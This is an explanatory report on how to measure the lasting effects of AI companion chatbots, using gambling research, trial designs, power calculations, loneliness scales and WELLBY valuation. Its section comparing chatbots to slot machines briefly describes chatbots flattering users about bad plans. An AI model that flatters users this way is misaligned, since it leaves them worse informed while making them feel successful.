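Surveys usually identify problem gamblers with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). It has nine questions about the past 12 months, such as whether people bet more than they could afford to lose, returned to try to win back their losses, borrowed money to gamble or felt guilty. They answer each question "never" (0), "sometimes" (1), "most of the time" (2) or "almost always" (3), for a total between 0 and 27.

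| Score | Usual label |
|---|---|
| 0 | Non-problem gambling |
| 1–2 | Low risk |
| 3–7 | Moderate risk |
| 8 or more | Problem gambling |

The index relies on self-reports, but its questions cover loss of control and consequences instead of enjoyment, so someone who loves gambling could score 20.

The measured size of the problem depends heavily on the cutoff score researchers choose. In 2023, 23.9% of British adults who had gambled in the past year scored at least 1, while 0.4% scored 20 or more, according to *Gambling and its association with psychological distress among different population groups*. In *Intersection of gambling with smoking and alcohol use in Great Britain*, Kock, Cox and colleagues (2024) counted any score above zero as a risk of harm, even if the person only sometimes felt guilty about gambling and had no other difficulty.

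People also move in and out of these categories. The Quinte Longitudinal Study surveyed more than 4,000 adults in Ontario every year from 2006 to 2011. Among those who became problem gamblers, the problem most often lasted a single year, although some people had it for several years and relapses were common. Part of this movement is noise, because one changed answer can raise someone's score from 7 to 8 and put them in a different category.

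A yearly percentage understates how many people a product harms over time, because some of the people harmed change from year to year. Suppose that 1% of adults have a gambling problem in any given year, and that each year half of them are people who have never had one before. After five years, 3% of adults will have had one.

A change in circumstances can also quickly change how often people gamble. For *Gambling by Young Adults in the UK During COVID-19 Lockdown*, Emond, Nairn and colleagues (2021) asked 2,632 members of a birth cohort the same questions three years apart, the second time in May 2020. They gambled less often during lockdown, when betting shops were shut and most sport was canceled. The fall is consistent with Hollenbeck and colleagues' finding that easy access matters, though almost everything else in the participants' lives had changed as well.

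### Slower spins and smaller stakes

Britain regulates some of the features that the experiments tested. Since October 2021, each spin of an online slot game has had to last at least 2.5 seconds. The same rules banned autoplay, which spins without the player pressing anything, and celebratory effects for payouts no bigger than the stake. In April 2025 the government limited online slot stakes to £5 a spin, and in May it lowered the limit to £2 for people aged 18 to 24.

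These limits still allow large losses. At 2.5 seconds a spin, a player can make 1,440 spins an hour. If the game keeps 5% of stakes, someone who plays without a break can expect to lose £360 an hour at the £5 limit and £144 at the £2 limit. Either amount is more than the median gambler in the Lloyds data spent in a year.

The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, reported that play became less intense after the 2021 changes and that it saw no sign of players raising their stakes to compensate. These findings are encouraging, but they don't show that fewer people got into debt. Some players may also have gone to unlicensed sites, where the Commission can't see them.

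The rules took effect everywhere in Britain at once, so there is no unaffected region to use as a comparison. Researchers can instead compare people aged 24 and 25, who are alike in most respects but face different maximum stakes. If the lower limit for 24-year-olds prevents harm, missed payments should be less common among them than among 25-year-olds.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of these mechanisms have counterparts in chatbots. Replies arrive within seconds, and users don't know what the next one will be. A near miss has no obvious equivalent. The closest thing to a loss presented as a win may be a flattering reply to a bad plan, which makes the user feel successful but leaves them worse informed. Nobody has shown that these features affect chatbot users the way they affect slot machine players.

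Gambling and chatbot use differ more in what people lose. A gambler loses money, and the odds guarantee that players as a group will lose. An hour with a chatbot might replace television or a phone call from a daughter, and the usage log would look identical in both cases. Some of the Lloyds measures suggest a possible partial substitute for counting money lost, since payments at 3 a.m. gave information about customers' sleep that they hadn't reported. But a night worker might also be awake at 3 a.m., and someone with insomnia may benefit from talking to a chatbot at that hour.

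How a company charges also affects how much it gains from extreme use. A casino earns more from someone who can't stop. A companion company with a flat monthly fee earns the same from someone who chats for six hours a day as from someone who chats for one, and spends more on computing for the heavier user. It has a reason to keep people subscribed, but less reason than a casino to want extreme use. Charging per message, selling virtual gifts or showing advertisements would bring its incentives closer to a casino's.

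Unlike slot machines, companions may also provide social support. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports a survey of student Replika users in which 90% said they were lonely and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the support made them less lonely.

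### The dispute over AI addiction

The survey was one of 12 studies in a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which Dolan covered in December 2026. The reviewers counted chatbot use as problematic only if the person lost control over the habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or continued despite conflict and real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance wasn't enough. By that standard, the studies didn't show that people develop a distinct behavioral addiction to chatbots or robots.

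The review is narrower than that conclusion may suggest. The researchers did not try to include every study, and two of the 12 they included were preprints. The original search logs had been lost, so they had to go back and verify each source. Finding no proof of addiction in these studies doesn't show that addiction doesn't occur, especially since many of them weren't designed to detect it.

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* similarly argues against the addiction label. Researchers have already developed at least four questionnaires intended to measure ChatGPT addiction, all adapted from the criteria for substance use disorders. The paper argues that intensive use alone is not an addiction, and that researchers need convincing evidence of impaired control and negative consequences before calling it one. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* warns against treating a high score on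 its own dependence scale as proof of harm.

Other researchers find the addiction framework useful. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of the field, found that many studies use its criteria, such as tolerance (needing more for the same effect) and withdrawal, although no official diagnosis of AI addiction exists. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares withdrawal with the grief and anger Replika users felt when they lost erotic role-play. Grief alone can't establish addiction, so researchers would also need to know whether those users had tried and failed to cut down, and what harm the habit had done them.

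For now, the skeptics have the stronger argument about the word "addiction", but that doesn't settle whether a minority of users come to serious harm. Muggleton and colleagues found that more gambling was associated with worse outcomes even at levels well below anything a doctor would diagnose. A chatbot could likewise damage the marriage or sleep of someone who doesn't meet the criteria for a disorder.

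Some harms may also be too rare for the trials so far to detect. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue from clinical observations that intensive use can reinforce false beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Such observations can't show how often this happens, or whether the same people would have become ill anyway. But if it happened to one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would have about an 80% chance of including no cases.

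## Which study designs can separate a fading effect from a lasting one?

To tell a fading effect from a lasting one, researchers have to compare people with and without the product early on and again months later. A larger trial has a better chance of catching rare harms, but a four-week trial can't show what happens in month six, however many people take part. Researchers can use several designs to make both comparisons, each suited to a slightly different question.

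| Design | What researchers randomize | What they can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned use | Who gets the product | The effect of starting | Participants may differ from people who choose the product |
| Withdrawal | Who gives it up | The effect of stopping, for current users | Misses people who refuse to stop |
| Varied length of use | When people start or stop | How the effect changes over time | Needs many people in each group |
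| Encouragement | Who gets an offer or reminder | The effect on people the offer persuades | Needs a huge sample if few people respond |
| Staggered rollout | Ideally, which places get it first | The effect on a whole community | Places may already be changing in different ways |
| Company holdout | Which users go without a feature | The effect of the feature over years | Loses track of people who leave |
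| Panel survey | Nothing | Which changes tend to come first | Can't rule out other causes |

### Starting, stopping and length of use

In an assigned-use trial with repeated surveys, the effect at each survey is the difference between the groups at that time. Users' change since their first day is a poor measure of the effect, because winter or an election can change everyone's mood.

To show that an effect faded, researchers have to test whether it changed between the earlier and later measurements. They sometimes call an effect temporary just because it was statistically significant in week 1 but not in week 12. Suppose a chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.10 SD in week 1 and 0.07 SD in week 12, and either estimate could be off by up to 0.08. Only the week 1 result is significant, but the two estimates are so close that the effect may not have faded at all.

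The control group's activity can hide a fading effect. If the control group plays word games, for example, people may tire of the games as quickly as they tire of the chatbot. The gap between the groups would then stay the same while both activities lost their appeal. Researchers could detect this by adding a third group that gets neither.

Trials that assign people to use a product work best with people who are new to it. Zhao and colleagues note that such people are becoming scarce as AI spreads, and that withdrawal trials can study people who already use AI regularly. But the effect of stopping isn't simply the reverse of the effect of starting. If someone has lost a friendship because of a companion app, deleting the app won't restore it, so a two-week withdrawal trial would miss that harm.

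Some effects of stopping may also take time to appear. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI for 14 days felt no more competent or in control of their lives than the control group when the break ended, but two weeks later they felt more of both. This could be a delayed benefit, though many people had dropped out by then.

A more direct way to study how an effect changes over time is to randomize how long people have had the product. A company could give a feature to some randomly chosen users in January, others in April and others in June, then survey everyone on the same day in July. The groups would have had the feature for six, three and one months, but the season and the news would affect them all alike. Comparing them with a group that never got the feature would show whether it had made any of them better off.

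### Offers, rollouts and holdouts

Researchers can't always tell people what to use, but they can randomize an encouragement, such as a free subscription. Suppose 30% of the people who get the offer use a companion, compared with 10% of those who don't, and that the group with the offer ends up 0.02 SD less lonely. If the offer affected loneliness only by getting people to use the companion, then:

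effect of use = 0.02 ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.10 SD

The calculation gives the effect on people who used the companion because of the offer. People who would have paid for it anyway might react quite differently. The result is wrong if the offer itself cheers people up.

Allcott and colleagues used the same logic in their large Facebook and Instagram trials. People paid to stay off the platform still used it on 15 to 20% of days, so the researchers scaled up the difference between groups to estimate the effect of staying off completely.

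A company could stagger a product's rollout and choose at random which towns or universities get it first. This would avoid the problem with Facebook's early spread, which began at elite universities and so made early and late adopters hard to compare. But if only 5% of a town's residents take up a companion and each becomes 0.10 SD less lonely, the town's average loneliness falls by only 0.005 SD, unless other residents are affected too. A staggered rollout is therefore better suited to studying products that many people use, or harms that show up in official records.

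Companies can also hold a feature back from a random group of users for years. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random group, which made up 0.5% of its users in 2022. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 53,166 people, some from this group and some who saw the usual ads. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth had worked there before.

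People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't. Yet the typical person wanted about the same payment to give it up for a month, $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who judged the ads only by time spent would conclude that they made Facebook noticeably worse, even though the payments show little difference.

The survey invitation appeared in people's Facebook feeds, so anyone the ads had driven away couldn't answer it. A holdout for a companion feature would have the same problem unless the company kept surveying people after they left. Many holdouts also withhold every new feature at once, so it's hard to tell which one mattered.

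### Why a panel needs to separate people from changes

Suppose Ana chats with a companion for 40 minutes a day in March and 80 in April, and her loneliness falls from 8 to 6 out of 10. Ben goes from 5 minutes to 15, and his loneliness falls from 3 to 2. Ana uses the companion more than Ben and is lonelier, so a researcher who compares the two would suspect harm. But both are less lonely in the month when they use it more, so a researcher who follows either of them over time would suspect a benefit.

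The cross-lagged panel model, the usual way to analyze a panel, mixes differences between people with changes within each person. It tests whether use in March predicts loneliness in April among people who reported equal loneliness in March. But one month's answer is a noisy measure of how lonely someone usually is. Suppose Ana, a heavy user who is usually lonely, has a good week in March and gives the same answer as someone who is rarely lonely. If lonelier people tend to chat more, heavy use will predict loneliness in April even if chatting has no effect on it.

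Richard Lucas's *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (2023) discusses this problem and the newer models that allow for stable differences between people by estimating each person's usual level and looking at departures from it. These models need at least three surveys, so researchers couldn't apply them to Zhang and colleagues' two surveys of Character.AI users.

Lucas's critics reply in *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* that the newer models aren't inherently better. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, notes that defenders of the older model think many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences. For example, if Ana had chatted heavily with a companion AI for two years before the first survey and had become lonelier because of it, a newer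 model would treat the extra loneliness as her usual level and miss the harm.

Following the same person over time doesn't rule out other causes of a change, such as a breakup. Rohrer and Murayama (2023) advise researchers to define the effect they want to estimate before they choose a design or a model. Estimating a lasting effect will usually require randomization.

### How Google measured learning

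People who search on Google gradually learn whether its ads are worth clicking. To measure this learning, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, 2015) showed two random groups different versions of the search page, usually for about three months. For example, one group might see more ads than the other.

After the three months, the researchers gave both groups the same page, so any difference in how the groups then clicked had to come from what they had seen before. They couldn't measure learning from changes in the click gap during the three months, because showing more ads also changes the number of clicks immediately. The size of that immediate change varies with the season and with other updates to the site, and these variations can be larger than the effect of learning.

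This method measures the learning only at the end. To track it along the way, the researchers also drew a fresh random sample each day from a large pool of people who normally saw the old page. They showed these people the new page for one day and compared them with people who had been seeing it all along. Both groups saw the same page that day, but only the second group had had time to get used to it.

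Across ten changes to the ads, people's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then leveled off, roughly following this curve:

change after t weeks = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here k is the speed of learning. If k were 0.2 per week, people would make 55% of the final change in four weeks and 91% in twelve. The Google team found strong long-term effects on phones, and the company cut the number of mobile search ads by about half over two years.

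A company could use the same method to measure how much users adapt to an AI feature, such as a warmer manner. It would randomly assign users to a warm or a plain version for three months, then randomly switch half of each group to the other version for a week. The table shows invented ratings, out of 100, of how much people enjoyed that final week.

| Version in the past three months | Warm version this week | Plain version this week |
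|---|---|---|
| Warm | 62 | 50 |
| Plain | 70 | 56 |

The warm version is 14 points more enjoyable than the plain one among people used to the plain version, but only 6 points more enjoyable among people who keep the version they had. The lead is smaller because people who have had the warm version for three months enjoy it 8 points less than people who are new to it, as the warm column shows.

The plain column shows a downside of getting used to warmth. People switched from the warm version to the plain one enjoy it 6 points less than people who have had the plain version all along. Boredom with warmth alone shouldn't have lowered their enjoyment of the plain version. They may have raised their standards, or they may miss the warm version. They could also be using the rating scale more harshly, so the company should record their behavior as well as their ratings.

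The method can also detect effects on people's lives. If two groups have the same AI this week but one is lonelier, the difference must come from the previous three months. This works only if the company surveys everyone it originally assigned, including people who have left.

Giving someone a warm companion for one day and then taking it away would be unkind, and one day is too short to get to know it. A company could instead give the companion to a small new group each month and let its members keep it.

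### Predicting next year from this month

Companies rarely want to wait a year for an answer, so they rely on surrogate outcomes, early measurements that stand in for later ones. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumor size to predict survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measurements into one prediction.

Suppose a six-week trial finds that a companion improves people's mood by 0.20 SD and reduces their time with friends by 0.10 SD. Researchers then turn to an older panel that followed other people for a year. There, each extra SD of mood at six weeks goes with 0.30 SD more life satisfaction a year later, and each extra SD of time with friends goes with 0.20 SD more. In the simplest version of the method, they multiply each effect by its link to the later outcome and add the results:

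predicted effect = (0.20 × 0.30) + (−0.10 × 0.20) = 0.04 SD

The trial has to be a fair comparison, and the link between early and late outcomes has to be the same in the trial as in the older panel. The World Bank's Development Impact blog warns, for instance, against using Mexican records to predict the results of a job program in Guatemala.

The key assumption, which statisticians call surrogacy, is that the product affects the later outcome only through the early measurements. This may fail in Athey and colleagues' example of smaller school classes, which may raise children's later earnings by improving social skills that test scores don't fully capture. Researchers can't check surrogacy with the data they usually have, because the trial doesn't record the later outcome and the older panel doesn't include the product.

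Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of results. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters, using data from three other sites. The predictions were close to the real long-term effects. But having a job in the second year is much like having one in the ninth, whereas enjoying a chatbot is quite different from being satisfied with life.

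Suppose a company uses early enjoyment as its only surrogate for later life satisfaction. In its older data, people who enjoy their evenings 1 SD more in week two are 0.30 SD more satisfied with life a year later. A new AI companion raises early enjoyment by 0.40 SD, so the company predicts a gain of 0.12 SD in life satisfaction. But the companion also slowly takes time away from friends, which lowers life satisfaction by 0.15 SD. Even if the early enjoyment produces the full 0.12 SD gain, the true effect is −0.03 SD. If people get used to the companion and that gain disappears, the effect is −0.15 SD.

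In the surrogate paradox, a product improves an early measurement, and people who score higher on that measurement usually do better later, but the product still leaves its users worse off. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions that rule the paradox out. One is that the product does no harm that the early measurement misses, and nobody knows whether a new companion AI meets that condition.

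Differences in temperament can also mislead the company. Cheerful people tend to enjoy their evenings and be satisfied with their lives, so the two would be correlated even if a pleasant evening had no lasting effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes can make a predicted long-term effect too large.

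Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts, including staff from 15 online platforms. Most thought effects rarely change from good to bad over time, or from bad to good. Across 200 Netflix tests, two-week results would have led to the same launch decision as two-month results 95% of the time.

The exceptions often involved content quality. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, who were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but by three months they were watching more than a group without the change. Flattery from a chatbot may be a similar quality problem that appeals to users at first but tires them later.

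This record is less reassuring about well-being than it looks. Companies tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run for a long time aren't typical. More importantly, these companies were mostly predicting activity and revenue. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs that an occasional Pinterest user would soon be active at least three days a week, rather than signs that their life would improve.

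Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-term results in several studies. For companion AI, such a library would have to start with some year-long trials. After a few of those, companies could use shorter trials of similar features with more confidence.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, which they call 80% power. For this, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate. When two groups each have n people, the standard error is √(2/n) in SD units, so:

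people per group = 2 × 2.8² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

Detecting an effect half as large therefore takes four times as many people. Measuring everyone before the trial reduces the number needed, because researchers can then adjust for existing differences. If scores before and after the trial have a correlation of r, the number falls to (1 − r²) times the original. Dropout raises it again. The table assumes a correlation of 0.6 and a dropout rate of 30%.

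| Effect (SD) | People per group | With a baseline survey | With a baseline survey and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 170 | 110 | 160 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 250 | 360 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,000 | 1,440 |
| 0.06 | 4,360 | 2,790 | 3,990 |

Going without Facebook had an effect of about 0.06 SD, and most AI trials so far would probably have missed an effect that small.

Detecting that an effect has faded can take even more people. Suppose a benefit of 0.10 SD in the first month halves by the sixth. Researchers then have to detect a change of 0.05 SD, and chance affects both measurements. If people's scores in the two months correlate at 0.6, that takes about 5,000 people per group before dropout. If an encouragement changes the behavior of only one person in five, the trial needs 25 times as many people as one in which everyone complies.

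Recruiting extra people makes up for the numbers lost to dropout, but it doesn't fix the bias if different kinds of people leave each group. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 86% of the group that gave up AI for 14 days completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 74% of the control group. So about 14% of those who finished in the 14-day group may be people who would have dropped out of the control group. The researchers found an effect of 0.10 SD on loneliness, but if these people were 0.5 SD less lonely than the group's other finishers, the 14-day group would look 0.07 SD less lonely even if giving up AI did nothing.

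The statistical adjustments should remove some of this bias, and an alternative adjustment gave similar results. It's better to prevent the bias by paying people for every survey, whether or not they still use the product, and by contacting them outside the app.

### Keeping a year-long trial fair and safe

Participants who guess what researchers hope to find may answer accordingly. Their enthusiasm about being in a trial may also wear off, which would look like adaptation to the product. Giving every group some version of the AI and describing the study as a comparison of versions makes the aim harder to guess. Users in Facebook's ad holdout don't know they are in it, which avoids both problems but leaves them unable to object to taking part.

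To find effects on non-users, researchers could ask each participant to name a partner or close friend and survey that person too. A friend might notice fewer phone calls before the participant does.

Vulnerable people pose the hardest ethical problem. Excluding them makes a trial safer, but it leaves them using a product that nobody has tested on people like them. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, and offered information and support resources every week and at the end of the study. People who are severely lonely or have recently been suicidal would also need quick access to a human professional, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial. Delaying a new feature for such people is usually safer than taking away a companion they already depend on.

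Kirk and colleagues used a model with downloadable weights, so nobody could change it during the trial. In a year-long trial, though, a frozen model would fall behind the products people use. Researchers could instead give all groups the same updates on the same day and randomize only the feature being studied. This would show the feature's effect across several models, which is probably closer to what a company needs to know.

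A model update can still be mistaken for adaptation. If enjoyment drops in month seven after an update, people may have tired of the feature, or the new model may be worse at it. Starting a new random group every few months helps, because researchers can then compare newcomers and long-standing users on the same model. If only the long-standing users have lost interest, the update probably isn't the cause.

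### A trial of one new feature

Suppose a company wants its AI companion to message users first every evening. Before launch, the company could recruit 4,500 consenting adult users and randomly assign 1,500 to each of three groups. It would tell all of them in advance that the messages may start late or stop early.

| Group | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Two weeks after the year |
|---|---|---|---|
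| Keep | On | On | On |
| Stop | On | Off | Off |
| Late | Off | Off | On |

An outside research team would survey everyone before the trial and after 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, including people who had deleted the app. Comparing the Keep and Late groups would show whether the messages help or harm people, and whether the effect grows or fades over the year. At month 12, neither the Stop group nor the Late group has the messages, so a difference between them would be an effect that lasted six months after the Stop group's messages ended.

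In the final two weeks, the Keep and Late groups would both get the messages, as in the Google method. If the Keep group enjoys them less than the Late group does, people in the Keep group have probably got used to them. All three groups would get the same model updates throughout.

With the correlation and dropout assumed above, 1,500 people per group is enough to detect an effect of 0.10 SD on life satisfaction or loneliness at month 12. Paying each person $100 for the surveys would cost the company $450,000. But the smallest fall in the effect that the trial could reliably detect between the first month and the last is about 0.11 SD, so an effect of 0.10 SD that halved over the year could easily look as if it had lasted. To detect that fall of 0.05 SD, the company would need about 7,200 people per group, which is feasible for an app with millions of users.

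## Which outcomes should be measured?

Even a year-long trial with thousands of people can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may make people feel better about the conversation but also leave them lonelier. If the researchers had asked only about the conversations, they would have concluded that the chatbot was beneficial.

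The table compares ten measures that a trial could use. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Measure | What it captures | How fast it can move | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | How someone feels right now | Minutes | Relief after a chat may be gone by morning |
| Life satisfaction | A person's overall rating of their life | Weeks to years | Small effects get lost among everything else that happens |
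| WHO-5 | Good mood, energy and interest over two weeks | Weeks | Has no questions about relationships |
| Depression and anxiety scales | Symptoms of illness | Weeks | Healthy people have little room to improve |
| UCLA loneliness scales | Feeling left out, isolated or short of company | Weeks to months | Some users may count the chatbot as company |
| Time with other people | Human contact | Days | Counts a dull meeting the same as dinner with a friend |
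| Sleep | Rest, and late-night use | One night | A new baby has the same effect as a new app |
| Dependence and separation distress | Trouble stopping, and sadness at losing the product | Days to months | Can mistake useful habits or fondness for a problem |
| Regret or later endorsement | Whether people stand by their use afterwards | Days to months | People justify their choices, and those who quit rarely answer |
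| Willingness to pay | What people would give to keep the product, or need to give it up | Immediately | Habit and craving raise the price |

This list leaves out meaning, which OECD guidelines treat as one of three parts of well-being, alongside people's feelings and their judgment of their lives. Someone whose evenings with a chatbot are pleasant but pointless could score well on most of the ten measures. Britain's national well-being survey measures meaning by asking people how worthwhile they feel the things they do are, and a trial could easily add that question.

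### What the questions look like

| Measure | Sample item | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) |
| WHO-5 | "I have felt calm and relaxed" | 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time) |
| Three-item loneliness scale | "How often do you feel isolated from others?" | 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often) |
| Separation distress, asked weekly | "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" | 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree) |

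The life satisfaction question comes from the British survey, and Kirk and colleagues used the sadness question in their four-week trial. The WHO-5 is a World Health Organization questionnaire with five positively worded items. One item, about waking up fresh and rested, gives some indication of how well people sleep. According to the *WHO-5 Well-being Index* (2024), people answer for the past two weeks, so answers given on the last day of a one-week trial would partly cover the week before it began.

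Researchers add up the five answers and multiply by four, for a score between 0 and 100. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being* gives 10 points as the smallest change that matters clinically. One step on one question is worth 4 points, so a person has to move at least three steps, for instance by answering one step higher on three of the five questions. A group average is harder to interpret, because a gain of 2 points could mean that everyone improved by an amount too small to matter, or that a fifth of users improved by 10 points and the rest stayed the same.

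Depression and anxiety scales have similar thresholds. The most common scales are the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about depression and runs from 0 to 27, and the GAD-7, which has seven about anxiety and runs from 0 to 21. In *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, patients who felt slightly better had improved by about 2 points more on either scale than patients who felt the same. But a 2-point change can easily happen by chance. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service Delivery* counts an improvement as reliable only if it is at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 5 on the GAD-7.

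Someone who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 3 can improve by at most 3 points but can get worse by 6 or more. In a trial with mostly healthy people, scales like this are therefore better at detecting serious harm than large benefits.

Time with other people is easier to define but hard to remember accurately. Zhang and colleagues relied on Character.AI users' own reports of it. A less subjective method is to have people carry a recorder that captures short clips of sound at random. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of 22 such studies, with more than 2,000 participants. It found that people spoke about 338 fewer words a day with each year from 2005 to 2019, a total drop of 28% that few of them could have reported in a survey. But the recorders also record friends who never agreed to join the study, so few companies could use them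 widely.

### Two ways of asking about loneliness

Folk and Dunn's year-long survey found a link between chatbot use and later loneliness when it measured loneliness with a single question, but no significant link when it used a broader, more stable measure. Earlier research helps explain the difference. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* (Mund, Maes and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which about half of the variation in answers to a single question was temporary, compared with about a quarter for a six-item scale. This temporary variation includes both random error and real changes in how people feel.

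The wording of a loneliness question also affects the answers. Single questions usually contain the word "lonely", while most longer scales avoid it because some people are ashamed to use it about themselves. Men report less loneliness than women when asked directly, but the gap disappears or reverses when the questions are indirect.

Chamberlain, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *Single-item versus scale*, compared two measures of loneliness among 43,235 middle-aged and older Canadians. One was a single question about how often they had felt lonely in the past week. The other was a short version of the UCLA scale, which asks how often people feel left out, feel isolated and lack companionship. Each measure classed just under a quarter of people as lonely, but only about 57% of those classed as lonely by one were also classed as lonely by the other. The two measures gave different results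 for 19% of the sample.

Sorting people into lonely and not lonely exaggerates small differences in their scores, so two measures can disagree about who is lonely even when their scores are close. Mund and colleagues found that scores on the different loneliness measures were highly correlated. Either direct or indirect questions would do for estimating the average loneliness of a large group. Asking both is safer for finding out which users an AI companion has made lonelier, and it takes only four questions. Britain's Office for National Statistics recommends using both.

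Companion AI adds a problem that these loneliness scales weren't designed to handle. A man who talks to a Replika character every night may say that he "hardly ever" lacks companionship because he counts the character. His score would improve even if he hadn't spoken to another person in a week. Whether that is a real benefit or a flaw in the measure depends on what loneliness is, so researchers should report how much time participants spend with other people alongside their loneliness scores.

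### Why the main outcome has to come first

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If they test several outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm rises. For k unrelated outcomes and a product that has no effect:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − 0.95^k

With all ten measures in the table, that comes to 40%. The real figure would be lower because the measures would be partly correlated. For example, lonely people also tend to be depressed. But a company could still publish whichever result favored its product, and a critic could publish whichever result counted against it.

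To prevent this, researchers can publish a plan before the trial that states the main outcome, when they will measure it and how they will analyze it. Fang and colleagues studied loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use in their trial of ChatGPT. If a product improved one of these and worsened another, readers would want to know which one the researchers had considered most important before seeing the results.

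Kirk and colleagues chose in advance to measure separation distress with their question about sadness. For health, they reduced the number of statistical tests by combining 23 questions into two scores, based on how the answers correlated before the trial. Combining questions also averages out some of the noise. But a single score for "emotional health" could stay the same if anxiety fell while depression rose.

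Researchers who name a main outcome should still pay attention to the others. If a trial of a companion finds no change in life satisfaction but a large drop in sleep, they should report the drop, say that they hadn't predicted it, and test for it again.

### When useful habits look like dependence

*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) warns that people who use AI heavily to work faster can get the same score as people who use it to cope with loneliness. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has an item about becoming "fully absorbed" when using a chatbot, according to *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults. This may well happen to a programmer who enjoys her work. Another common item, feeling "uneasy, anxious, or upset" without AI chatbots, is a better sign of trouble, though she might feel that way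 during an outage on the day of a deadline.

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, show both the promise and the limits of these scales. They surveyed 114 adults a year after asking them why they used AI. People with stronger motives of any kind, including purely practical ones, tended to report more problematic use later. Emotional use explained more of this link than frequency of use did. If this finding holds up, a company that watches only for heavy use will miss some people at risk.

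Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, at the end, so they can't tell whether it grew. They also left out the scale's questions about feeling irritable without access to AI and failing to cut down, because another questionnaire in their survey asked about similar things. Those questions come closest to measuring loss of control, which separates dependence from enthusiasm, so the shortened scale could more easily give a high score to someone who just likes AI a lot.

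Attachment can also increase without dependence. In an earlier five-week experiment with the same people, those assigned to use AI for emotional support became more attached to it but no more dependent on it. Researchers should measure sadness at saying goodbye to an AI, but they shouldn't count it as harm unless the person is also losing sleep, human company or control over their AI use.

### What a WELLBY counts

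Life satisfaction has one big advantage over the other measures, which is that governments already know how to compare it with money. A WELLBY, short for well-being-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Its value to society depends on the size of a gain, the number of people who get it and how long it lasts:

WELLBYs = change in life satisfaction × people × years

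The table applies this to a chatbot that raises a user's life satisfaction by 0.12 points at first. The last column uses the British government's standard value of £13,000 per WELLBY.

| What happens to the 0.12-point gain | WELLBYs per user in a year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It lasts all year | 0.12 | £1,560 |
| It stops after one month | 0.01 | £130 |
| It halves every month | 0.014 | £188 |
| It stops after one month, and a loss of 0.02 points follows for the other eleven | −0.008 | −£108 |

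A survey in the first week would produce the same results in all four cases. In the fourth, the loss that follows the gain is a sixth as large but lasts long enough to outweigh it.

British officials can use WELLBYs when they decide whether a policy is worth its cost. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) supplements the Green Book, the government's manual for such decisions, and tells analysts to use well-being evidence alongside the older methods. The £13,000 is the midpoint of a range. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives the low value as £10,000, based on the price the Treasury already put on a year of good health, and the high value as £16,000, based on research on income and life satisfaction. The choice of value matters much less than how long the effect lasts, which changes the answer twelvefold in the first two rows.

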